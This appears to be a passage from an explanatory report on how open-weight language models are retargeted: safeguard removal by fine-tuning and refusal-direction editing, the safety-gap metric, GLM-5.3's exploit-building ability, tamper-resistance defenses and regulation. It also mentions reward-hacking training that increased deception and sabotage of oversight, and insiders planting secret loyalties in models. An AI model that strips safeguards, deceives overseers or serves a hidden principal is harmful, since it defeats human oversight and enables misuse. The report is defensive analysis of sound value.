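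Susceptibility also varied widely between models. The average shift was 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B, 0.079 for Gemma 4 31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Ministral also lost nearly 7 points on ability tests, so some of its shift may reflect reduced ability. Qwen3.8's small shift might be due to its design, since the adapters changed attention in only 16 of its 64 layers. Average refusal rates changed by no more than about 6 percentage points across the eight models. Gemma 3 12B had a shift of 0.220 even though it refused slightly more often.

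### Agents fine-tuned on ordinary work

A business is more likely to fine-tune an agent on routine tasks than on insecure code or bad advice. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* gives detailed results for three models trained on harmless web navigation. Each cell in this table gives the rate before and after fine-tuning, and the last column is the total minus completed and refused tasks.

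| Model | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused | Harmful tasks neither completed nor refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.4% → 22.4% | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.7% → 7.9% | 44.4% → 30.2% |
| GLM-4-9B | 5.5% → 17.0% | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% | 69.8% → 41.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.0% → 7.3% | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% | 82.5% → 30.2% |

Only Llama refused less often after fine-tuning. Qwen refused more often, yet it completed four times as many harmful tasks because it failed at far fewer of them. Much of the added danger therefore came from the models getting better at using websites. With code, refusals sometimes fell further. Fine-tuning cut Gemini 2.0 Flash's refusals from 20 to 3 percent, while raising its success on harmless tasks from 51 to 84 percent and its completion of harmful ones from 50 to 78 percent.

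In these results, a user requested every harmful task, and the agents became better at carrying out such tasks or less likely to refuse them. The results therefore don't show agents acquiring harmful aims, despite the paper's title.

### From harmful answers to a lasting goal

The main tests of emergent misalignment score one answer at a time, so they don't show how a model would behave during a long task. Suppose an agent takes ten steps and each has an independent 6 percent chance of being harmful, the rate from Betley and colleagues' larger set of questions. About 46 percent of its tasks would include at least one harmful step, but fewer than one in a trillion would be harmful throughout. If the agent instead adopted a harmful character at the first step in 6 percent of tasks and kept it, those tasks would be harmful from beginning to end. Tests of single answers would give both agents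 the same score, though only the second behaves as if it has a lasting goal.

A model might keep playing a character once it has started, since each new piece of text depends on what came before. But fine-tuning can also quickly reverse a change of character. Wang and colleagues used about 200 harmless examples to eliminate misalignment in a model trained on insecure code. Rao and colleagues saw misalignment drop sharply after only 40 examples of good financial advice, and the model then seemed immune to further bad training. Most of that immunity disappeared when they made the good answers as short as the bad ones.

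*Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that after such repairs, models can give no misaligned answers on standard tests but still misbehave when a prompt contains cues associated with the original bad data. Misbehavior that appears only in certain contexts is weaker evidence that the model has the same goal in every context, but it could still persist through a long task in which the cue keeps appearing.

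Of these results, the closest to misconduct by an agent comes from reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. Wang and colleagues found that training on reward hacking in real coding tasks didn't cause broad misalignment on their usual questions, but did increase deception and sabotage of oversight. That behavior could serve a lasting goal, or it could be habits learned from gaming the scores. To distinguish the two, researchers could give the agent a long, harmless task with no score to game, block its first attempt at sabotage, and check whether it looks for another way.

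## How much does retargeting add to the risk of misuse?

A person can misuse any model that is capable of something dangerous and complies when asked, even if the model never develops aims of its own. Because refusals are so easy to remove, the added risk depends mostly on what the model can do without them and on what the same person could already do with other tools.

### The safety gap

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, estimate how much dangerous ability a model's safeguards are holding back. By effective dangerous capability they mean a model's capacity to give accurate, usable answers to harmful requests. They know of no benchmark that measures this directly, and publishing one could itself be a security risk, so they multiply two scores:

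effective dangerous capability = A × C

The safety gap is the increase in A × C when someone removes a model's safeguards. A is the model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, and C is the share of openly harmful requests it complies with.

The figures in this example are invented, and they assume that removing the safeguards leaves accuracy unchanged.

| Invented model | Accuracy (A) | Compliance (C), before → after | A × C, before → after | Safety gap |
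|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 40% | 20% → 95% | 0.08 → 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Large | 80% | 10% → 95% | 0.08 → 0.76 | 0.68 |

The two models score the same with their safeguards in place, but the large model scores twice as high when the safeguards are removed, because the same rate of compliance gives access to twice as much knowledge. A developer who tested only the finished chat models would miss this difference. Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their open-weight models for dangerous abilities after removing the safeguards.

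The researchers measured how often chat models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with between 0.5 and 405 billion weights, complied with 1,111 requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. They removed the safeguards by fine-tuning on a few dozen examples or by editing out the refusal direction. The second method did less damage to the quality of ordinary answers. In both families, the safety gap was wider in larger models.

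The trend is more trustworthy than any single value. A and C are measured on different questions, so their product doesn't measure whether a model complies with the requests it could answer well. Also, guessing on a four-option test gives 25 percent accuracy, so a model that knew nothing and always complied would score 0.25.

### A model with few refusals to remove

The safety gap is close to zero for any model that already complies, however dangerous the model is. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) released in June 2026, already complied with one kind of task. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gave it 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, and it refused most of them, even when the testers added a public jailbreak. They also gave it 10 tasks that stated no malicious purpose but involved building exploits,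 which are programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model never refused these tasks, so an attacker who left out the reason for such a request had no safeguard to remove.

Z.ai announced a stronger model, GLM-5.3, on August 14. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) explains that Z.ai trained the model to find security flaws by letting it practice in controlled environments. The company held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, believed this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying an open release.

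*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that Z.ai's protections consisted of screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is built into the weights, and Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified or used the model after release. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then published all 320 billion weights under the MIT license, which permits almost any use or modification.

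CAISI published an assessment on September 17 that found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Anthropic published its own tests on September 29 in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026). In those tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12 percent). Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected defenders five months earlier, did so in 56.

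Anthropic also tested GLM-5.3 with its safeguards removed, and that version complied with every harmful request, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026). If the requests were comparable, removing the safeguards increased the compliance an attacker could get with simple techniques by at most 36 percentage points, and possibly not at all. Publishing a highly capable model with weak safeguards created most of the danger, and retargeting added the rest.

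Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and its decision to restrict Mythos Preview looks better if unrestricted models are dangerous. But testers that don't sell rival models also found GLM-5.3 highly capable. Japan's AI Safety Institute rated its ability to develop exploits at more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In tests by the security research firm Irregular, it completed 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) notes that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

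The evidence on safeguards is weaker. The range of 64 to 100 percent comes from Anthropic alone, and CAISI had found GLM-5.2 moderately robust to public jailbreaks. But CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 never refused to build exploits, which fits Anthropic's conclusion that Z.ai's safeguards do little to prevent this kind of misuse.

### Modified models in circulation

An attacker may not have to remove a model's safeguards, because other people publish models with the safeguards already removed. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing open-weight models, hosted more than 6,500 models without safeguards in July 2026. This count is based on the models' tags. It indicates how common these models are, but not how many are capable enough to be dangerous or how many people use them.

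Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models meant to disrupt systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code. In early October, the site took down a version of GLM-5.3 advertised for offensive cyber operations. 何 reports that other modified models from the same uploader stayed up, including a version of GLM-5.3 that supposedly refused only 7.5 percent of harmful requests. The policy depends on what a model is for, but a model that answers everything has no single purpose. Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face has drawn more attention to how the site enforces its rules.

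Specialists disagree about whether the site should host these models. The developer of one removal tool says most demand comes from legitimate research. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert, sees clear risks in giving the models away but accepts that they help security professionals investigate vulnerabilities. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits don't justify the risks, because nobody can control a model after its release. Andrew Arditi, one of the researchers who identified the refusal direction, favors letting people study and customize models without removing nearly every restriction.

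Taking down a modified model wouldn't stop a skilled attacker, who could download the original and cheaply remove its refusals. It would do more to stop people who can't remove the refusals themselves.

### Worst-case tests and marginal risk

The safety gap compares a model with a modified version of itself. A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights also needs to know its marginal risk, which is the harm people could do with the model that they couldn't do with the tools they already have. A model can have a large safety gap and little marginal risk if equally capable models are already public. GLM-5.3 may be closer to having a small safety gap and a large marginal risk, at least for building exploits.

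OpenAI studied marginal risk before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous a well-equipped attacker could make the larger model. They trained it to stop refusing, then used reinforcement learning to make it as capable as they could in biology, where it could browse the web, and in computer security, where it practiced on hacking challenges.

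The modified gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of capability in both fields. It may have been slightly better at biology than other open-weight models, but it didn't substantially advance what such models could do. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

This was a harder test than measuring the safety gap, because Wallace and colleagues taught the model new skills as well as removing its refusals. If a model adds little to the available tools even with that extra training, retargeting alone should add less. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and its conclusion depended on the attack methods and rival models of August 2025. The weights stay public while methods of eliciting and training abilities improve, so a worst-case estimate made before release can later understate the risk.

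The choice of baseline can also change the conclusion. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in building exploits for 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. The scores below come from CAISI, including its later assessment of the open-weight Kimi K3, and from Z.ai figures that Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters.

| Model | Weights | ExploitBench score | Tester |
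|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21.4% | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 32% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 54.4% | Z.ai |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38.1% | CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 40.7% | CAISI |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 57.2% | CAISI |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Closed | 78.0% | Z.ai |

The two testers may have used different settings, so small differences between their scores mean little. GLM-5.3 scored about 22 points higher than Kimi K3 and 33 points higher than GLM-5.2, which had been public for only about two months when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Each release in a series can look like a modest increase over the last even when the total increase is large, so a developer who always compares a new model with the latest open one will never measure the total increase.

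A closed model's full ability is a poor baseline for what an attacker already has, because most attackers can't get access to it. GLM-5.3 adds nothing to what AI can do when compared with Mythos 5, but Mythos 5 is a version of Claude Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic offers it only to vetted organizations. CAISI likewise tested the other closed models with their external filters switched off, which ordinary customers can't do.

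Closed models are more useful for estimating how long defenders have to prepare. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well in computer security as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software during the head start that Mythos Preview gave them. A shorter lag leaves defenders less time to write and install fixes for the flaws they find.

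### The case that the danger is overstated

In October 2026, Nathan Lambert pointed in the newsletter *Interconnects* to a lack of serious attacks publicly attributed to open-weight models, which might suggest that they weren't yet causing serious harm. One possible exception is an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Researchers at the company Dream found in August that the attackers had used open-source AI agents. But an open-source agent can run on a closed model, and the finding doesn't establish that anyone had removed a model's safeguards.

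A lack of known attacks is weaker evidence for open-weight models than for closed ones. Anthropic has documented criminals and spies using Claude because it can examine how customers use its service. Z.ai can't see how people use a copy of GLM-5.3 running on someone else's computers, and the victim of an attack may be unable to tell which model wrote the code. Publicly documented misuse will therefore tend to involve closed models, whichever kind attackers prefer. Lambert's observation can't rule out hidden attacks, though this doesn't show that any are happening.

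Attackers also face practical limits. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that attackers' skills lag behind the models' abilities and that many of the AI-made exploits seen so far are weak. Hardware is another obstacle. Just storing GLM-5.3's 320 billion weights at 8 bits each takes 320 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary desktop computer has. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-center chips. A criminal group could rent similar chips, but an amateur probably couldn't run the full model at home. A biological attack would also require materials and laboratory skill.

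The models still fail often. GLM-5.3 never completed 10 of Irregular's 13 simulated attacks, and its exploits in Anthropic's tests were for known browser flaws, which are less useful against people who keep their software up to date. But low success rates give only limited protection when an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 12 percent chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 72 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The real figure could be much lower, because a model that fails once on a particular flaw may keep failing on it.

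Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that exploit-building is the wrong thing to focus on, because no single task holds back most of the criminal economy. A privately run agent could help with many tasks, and one person might manage several agents as they broke into networks, kept their access and spread to other machines. On this view, a model could greatly increase the amount of crime without being able to do anything a skilled criminal can't. The argument rests mostly on a forecast, and tests that score one exploit at a time don't measure how much a model would increase crime.

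Capable open-weight models also help defenders, sometimes because they refuse less. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models because safeguards kept leading US models from helping. Z.ai has reported that its models found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them of high or critical severity, and has offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. Giving vetted organizations access to a model like Mythos 5 provides some of the same benefits with less risk, but it doesn't help defenders who are outside the program when an attack begins.

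A commentary in Lawfare goes further, calling the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors an "unwinnable battle" and urging governments to focus on strengthening computer security. The narrowing lag that AISI measured supports the prediction that highly capable models will spread. Delaying their spread can still help, since several months are enough to repair many flaws. The value of any delay depends on whether defenders use the time, and a two-week delay like Z.ai's leaves very little time to update software across a large organization.

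### Insiders

An outsider who retargets an open-weight model controls only the copies they run, but someone inside an AI company could redirect the copies that everyone else uses by changing a single small file. Redirecting a large human workforce, by contrast, would mean persuading or replacing many people, some of whom might refuse or report it.

Something like this has happened on a small scale. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had made an unauthorized change to the system prompt. Users noticed almost immediately because the answers were so strange.

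In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about a more serious possibility, that the head of an AI company or another powerful insider could give models a secret loyalty. Such a model would appear to serve its users while advancing one person's interests, and it might pass the loyalty on to later models it helped to build. The danger would be greatest once AI systems did much of the work of companies, governments and armed forces, because a person seizing power would then need fewer people to cooperate.

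No publicly known model has a loyalty of this kind, and creating one would be harder than removing refusals. The model would have to recognize when to act for its hidden principal and behave normally the rest of the time. Fine-tuning can produce misbehavior that appears only when certain cues are present, which makes a secret loyalty plausible. But following one person's interests through a long and changing task requires much more than responding to a cue. The safety gap wouldn't measure this risk, because a secretly loyal model could still refuse harmful requests from everyone else.

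## Can a model be made to resist retargeting?

A safeguard's tamper resistance is the amount of effort needed to defeat it by tampering. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make the process laborious. The effort required depends on the attack, and researchers who design defenses have usually chosen the attacks, data and metrics for testing their own work.

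### Measuring resistance

To make results comparable, *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against the same nine kinds of tampering. Two fine-tune the model on harmless data, six fine-tune it on harmful data, and one alters its internal representations while it runs. The models had up to 8 billion weights, and five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which other researchers had added defenses.

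A defense may hold under one combination of training settings and fail under another. Hossain and colleagues therefore tried 40 combinations for each pairing of model and attack and kept the most harmful result, scored from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT. They excluded any result in which the model lost more than 10 percent of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Without that limit, a badly damaged model can look dangerous, because it may comply with every harmful request while getting most of the answers wrong. When the researchers searched only for the highest harmfulness score, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell from 59 to 18 percent.

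Even with the cap, every model had a worst-case harmfulness score above 0.74. Jailbreak-tuning was the most damaging attack for 14 of the 21 models, with an average score of 0.84, but plain fine-tuning on harmful data averaged 0.81 to 0.82, so an attacker would gain little from the more elaborate method. Larger models were no more resistant in smaller experiments with harmful adapters, where Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, both higher than the 8-billion-parameter models from the same families.

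The added defenses made little difference. One of them, TAR, lowered the worst-case score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.88 to 0.76, but it also cut the model's MMLU-Pro accuracy from about 45 to 18 percent before any attack. About 8 points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

### Training with tampering in mind

TAR belongs to a family of defenses that rehearse the attack during training. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, reviewed fifteen defenses and gave this family a general form:

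loss = L_align(θ) + λR(θ′), where θ′ = SimAttack(θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, and L_align is its error at refusing harmful requests and helping with ordinary ones. The algorithm simulates a short attack, which changes the weights to θ′. R is a penalty for outcomes the developer doesn't want after the attack, such as a model that has learned to comply with harmful requests, and λ sets how much that penalty counts. The goal is to find weights that are safe now and would still be safe a few steps into an attack. The defense Booster simulates a single step, while TAR simulates a longer run.

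Other defenses disrupt the model's representations of harmful material. Circuit breaking trains adapters so that a harmful request produces activations at right angles to the original ones, while the activations for harmless requests stay the same. A related method, RepNoise, pushes the activations for harmful text toward random noise. Both methods should leave little usable information for the later layers to process. However, the knowledge may still be in the weights, and further training can make it accessible again. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that circuit breaking quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned the protected models on ordinary, harmless text.

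A third family lets the attack go ahead but makes the model lose its abilities in the process. One example, SEAM, works through gradients, which record how a model's error responds to small changes in its weights. Let g_h be the gradient of the error on harmful examples and g_c the gradient of the error on ordinary tasks. A step of harmful fine-tuning moves the weights by −ηg_h, where η is the step size. The error on ordinary tasks then changes by about

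−η(g_h·g_c)

SEAM trains the model so that the two gradients point in opposing directions. This makes g_h·g_c negative, so the change is positive and each step toward harmful answers makes the model worse at everything else. But the formula approximates the change only for small steps, and nothing keeps the gradients opposed once the weights have moved far from where the developer left them.

### Why the protection wears off

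The developer has to prepare for attacks up to some limited size, and the attacker decides afterward how long to train. Suppose a defense protects against every change to the weights up to size R, and each training step changes them by s. An attacker who keeps moving the weights in one direction leaves the protected region after about R/s steps, so doubling R only doubles the number of steps needed.

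Zloczower and colleagues tested this by continuing one attack for longer than usual. They applied six defenses to each of four models with 7 or 8 billion weights, attacked each defended model at three training speeds, and measured the results at 21 points along the way. All 72 runs ended with a model more harmful than the one the developer would have released, and the average StrongREJECT score rose by 0.372. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest speed, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model.

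Other runs at the highest speed show how much the outcome varied. The capability score is the average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests.

| Model and defense | Harmfulness | Capability, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B with Vaccine | 0.013 → 0.393 | 0.451 → 0.537 |
| Zephyr-7B with CTRAP | 0.028 → 0.521 | 0.574 → 0.501 |
| Qwen3-8B with VAA | Peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | 0.455 → 0.255 |
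| Zephyr-7B with VAA | Never above 0.069 | 0.425 → 0.378 |

The attack on Vaccine produced a more harmful and more capable model. CTRAP, which is meant to make an attacked model collapse, removed only some of its ability. The attack on Qwen3 with VAA left a model that did little better than guessing, which is in one sense a success for the defender. VAA also kept Zephyr's harmfulness low throughout, but the model would have lost much of its ability before any attack, since the undefended Zephyr had a capability score of 0.664. The researchers ran each attack only once and tested no defenses that scramble representations.

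Hossain and colleagues got similar results when they rebuilt seven defenses. Four of them left average harmfulness under malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended level on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The defenses did better against a deliberately weak attack, which was short and used mostly harmless data. A carefully tuned version of Booster cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. When the same kind of attack was run at full strength, harmfulness was at least 0.82 with every version of the two defenses they tuned. Such defenses may therefore be somewhat useful to a business whose training data happens to contain a few bad examples, but they won't stop someone who is trying to remove the safeguards.

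### Wrong answers on purpose

*Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) instead assumes that the attacker will succeed in removing refusals. Its defense trains the model to give fluent but subtly wrong answers to hazardous requests once its refusal direction is gone. Training simulates the removal and rewards false answers only in that state, while separate penalties keep the unattacked model's behavior unchanged.

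Russinovich showed that a model can learn this kind of conditional behavior in a harmless experiment that trained Qwen3-14B to write a marker phrase in response to certain prompts. When training included the simulated removal, the marker appeared in 0.55 percent of responses before a real attack and 99.98 percent afterward. With ordinary training, it appeared in 78.31 percent before and 0.14 percent afterward.

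Seven of the eight models that received the full defense met criteria set in advance. After an attack, 51 to 90 percent of their answers to hazardous requests contained a mistake that a judge model rated as fatal to the procedure. That was 27 to 84 percentage points more than for undefended models under attack. An attacker who can't tell the good answers from the bad ones would have to check every detail, which is expensive in chemistry or biology.

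The protection is partial. By comparing 64 answers to the same question, a simulated attacker recovered a fully usable procedure for 8.3 percent of the prompts on Qwen3-14B, and for considerably more on some other models. The defense does nothing against jailbreak prompts, and it fails if the developer has already published an undefended version of the model. A false procedure can also be dangerous, and Russinovich acknowledges that safe use would need closer control over what the false answers contain. The defense could also distort safety tests. StrongREJECT could give a high harmfulness score to a model whose answers are convincing but useless, and researchers who remove a model's refusals to measure its real ability could underestimate that ability.

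### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

The defenses described so far all start from a model that already has the dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues instead tried to keep a model from acquiring it, by filtering weapons-related biology out of the pretraining text in up to two stages. The first stage flagged any document with at least two terms from a list that a language model had compiled from about 24,000 relevant papers. The second ran a small classifier on the flagged documents and restored those it labeled harmless.

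The researchers trained one model on unfiltered text and others on filtered text, each with 6.9 billion weights and 550 billion training tokens. The strictest filter used only the list of terms and removed 8.42 percent of the documents from the main stage of pretraining. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation used for training.

The standard test of what the models knew, WMDP-Bio, has four-option questions about biology that is related to weapons but is not itself dangerous. Someone who always picked the longest answer would get 46 percent right, so the researchers dropped the questions that three other language models could answer from the options alone. They also tested the models on a version that never showed the options side by side. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance, while their scores on unrelated subjects showed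 no overall decline.

The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as the best earlier defenses, which developers add after pretraining. Harmless fine-tuning didn't bring the knowledge back either. Because the models had little knowledge to bring out, the attacker had to teach them the subject from the beginning.

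More careful filtering wouldn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models the summary of a relevant paper with each question, the models answered well. Circuit breaking blocked this at first, but no combination of defenses held once the attacker had also fine-tuned the model. An agent with a search tool could find such papers itself. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could use the same search tool without the model. That may understate the danger, because human experts search for technical answers better than beginners do, and the same may be true of models. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

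O'Brien and colleagues also suggest why filtering does little about propensities, such as toxic language or a readiness to comply with harmful requests. To explain a laboratory technique, a model needs precise facts that come from a small share of its training documents, but it can be rude or obedient without them. They tested models that another team had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content, and found that these were not consistently harder to fine-tune for harm than unfiltered models.

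The researchers also tried teaching a model false biology, hoping that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than gaps in knowledge would be to fill. This was not clearly better than filtering alone, and the false documents often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

All these results come from small models without chat training, and the test covers factual knowledge rather than the ability to carry out an attack. A larger model might also work out some of the missing facts from the harmless text that remains, which Casper and colleagues list as an open question.

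### Skills that serve many goals

Filtering limits what a model can do for anyone, whatever its goal. That is acceptable for a narrow body of knowledge that few users need, but much less practical for a general skill such as programming. Finding a security flaw takes the same understanding of how programs work whether the goal is to repair the flaw or exploit it.

Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without weakening defensive security work. Removing hacking manuals from the training text might take away some specific techniques. But models can also learn to hack through practice, as GLM-5.3 did, and filtering documents does not affect that. Planning and persuasion are also hard to separate from useful work. For skills like these, a developer has to control what the model uses them for, and a small change can remove the safeguards that do this.

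### What thousands of steps cost

Casper and colleagues describe a large gap between how much resistance defenses are claimed to have and how much independent testers find. Papers that introduce defenses often report that the defenses withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. In tests by other researchers, the best have lasted only several hundred steps. Part of the gap comes from the units, since each step usually processes several examples. With 16 examples per step, 300 steps would use 4,800 examples.

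The rest seems to come from testing against too few attacks. Zloczower and colleagues report that other researchers overturned the original findings on TAR and RepNoise by changing details such as the random seed or the prompt format. Several defenses have also failed against simpler attacks than their designers had prepared for.

Even a correct count of steps is a poor guide to cost. The 10,000-step attacks on the filtered models took about 17 hours on two data-center chips, or 34 chip-hours. If a chip rents for $3 an hour, the full run costs about $100 and 3,000 steps about $30. Casper and colleagues also estimate that thousands of steps may cost tens of dollars. Someone who can run a hundred steps already has the equipment and skill to run thousands.

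Suitable training data may be harder to get than computing time. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the WMDP tests and accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and that truly dangerous material would probably be harder to collect. The difficulty of getting data protects a model that lacks dangerous knowledge much more than one that has it but refuses to share it, since a handful of examples can be enough to remove refusals.

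Larger models are also harder to modify. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Concordia AI and Z.AI, 2026), co-written by the developer of GLM-5.3, notes that fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise. It concludes that the risk from these models is concentrated among well-resourced actors, but acknowledges that one of these actors can share the modified model with everyone else.

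### Keeping the weights out of reach

A company with a closed model can use defenses that would be pointless on a model anyone can download. It can screen requests and answers with classifiers outside the model, so a user who gets the model to comply still has to get the answer past a classifier. It can watch for suspicious patterns of use and close accounts. It can also correct mistakes after release. When testers found that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o had made it flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version, which it could not have done for copies of gpt-oss on other people's computers.

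None of these layers is reliable alone. Bengio and colleagues report that attacks on safeguards have become less successful but still work at a high rate. A fine-tuning service gives attackers another way around safeguards, and the training data used in the jailbreak-tuning experiments got past companies' screening. Limiting which customers can fine-tune, or withdrawing the service as OpenAI is doing, gives stronger protection but also restricts people with legitimate uses for it.

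A provider that runs the fine-tuning can also repair the model afterward. In *SafeGene*, Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) made a reusable adapter that restores safe behavior after fine-tuning on harmless tasks. The developer trains it once for a family of models, then adjusts one number per selected layer for each new version. Fine-tuning had raised the average rate of harmful answers by 7.7 percentage points, and the adapter lowered it by 11.5 points, with almost no loss of accuracy on the tasks. But someone removing safeguards from a downloaded model would leave the adapter off. Methods that act during training, including those meant to prevent emergent misalignment, also need a provider who wants a safe result.

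Filtering can also be useful for closed models. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train a model without certain hazardous knowledge and connect it to a database of that knowledge only for trusted users. The model's ability to use information it is given is a weakness in an open-weight model, but here it would let the company control who gets the hazardous knowledge.

All of this depends on keeping the weights secret. According to Bengio and colleagues, some developers have committed to protecting their weights against criminal groups and insiders, while others have made no public commitment. AI data centers may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. Some improvements could come quickly, but securing buildings and the hardware supply chain would probably take years. Companies also lack the classified intelligence about threats that governments have.

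Developers also have options between open and closed release. A developer could let users run most of a model's layers and keep the others on its own server. Casper and colleagues warn that attackers can easily reconstruct a small missing part of a small model, and nobody knows how much of a large model a developer would have to hold back. A developer could also publish the model in encrypted form and control the encryption of its inputs, but current methods can handle only models with tens of millions of weights.

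### Rules that count computation

Regulators often use the amount of computation in training to decide which models need oversight. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities, and so classifies it as posing systemic risk. The European Commission's guidelines treat 10²³ operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose. Gomes (2026) explains in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that, under these guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification is significant. Removing safeguards takes so little computation that it falls below any such threshold.

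The attacks on the filtered models show the scale of the problem. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so fine-tuning 6.9 billion weights on 305 million tokens takes

6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations

That is about one eight-thousandth of 10²³, and about one part in 1,800 of the computation used to train the model. The attack was also unusually long. Editing out a model's refusal direction requires no training, so it would add almost nothing to a count of training computation. Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve this, because a hospital that fine-tunes a model on years of medical notes may use far more computation than someone who removes its refusals. A lower limit would therefore apply to the hospital before the attacker.

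Other rules apply to what people do with a modified model. Gomes points to the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which can make a company liable for a modified model it deploys. This gives businesses a reason to test again after fine-tuning, but it doesn't address non-commercial misuse. Gomes favors hardware controls, such as chips that keep a verifiable log of training runs. These might detect a long run in a data center, but an edit that takes minutes on an ordinary computer would be hard to detect this way.

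US export controls also act on hardware by restricting who can buy advanced chips, but they don't govern what a person does with a model after downloading it. Smugglers also evade them. Gomes cites a US case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The longest attack on the filtered models needed only two chips.

A rule can instead apply to the original developer before release. The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai recommends that developers of open-weight models, who can't add controls after release, set the capability levels that trigger further safety measures more conservatively than developers of closed models do. Such limits are of little use without a worst-case test like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such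 a test before release.

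## Does being retargetable make an agent likely to seek power?

Defenses against tampering aim to stop people from turning a model toward harmful goals, but an agent might also do harm while pursuing an ordinary goal. Most goals are easier to achieve with more resources, and few are achievable once someone has switched the agent off. Agents with very different final goals would therefore have reason to seek some of the same things, such as resources and continued operation. Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom developed this argument, which is called instrumental convergence.

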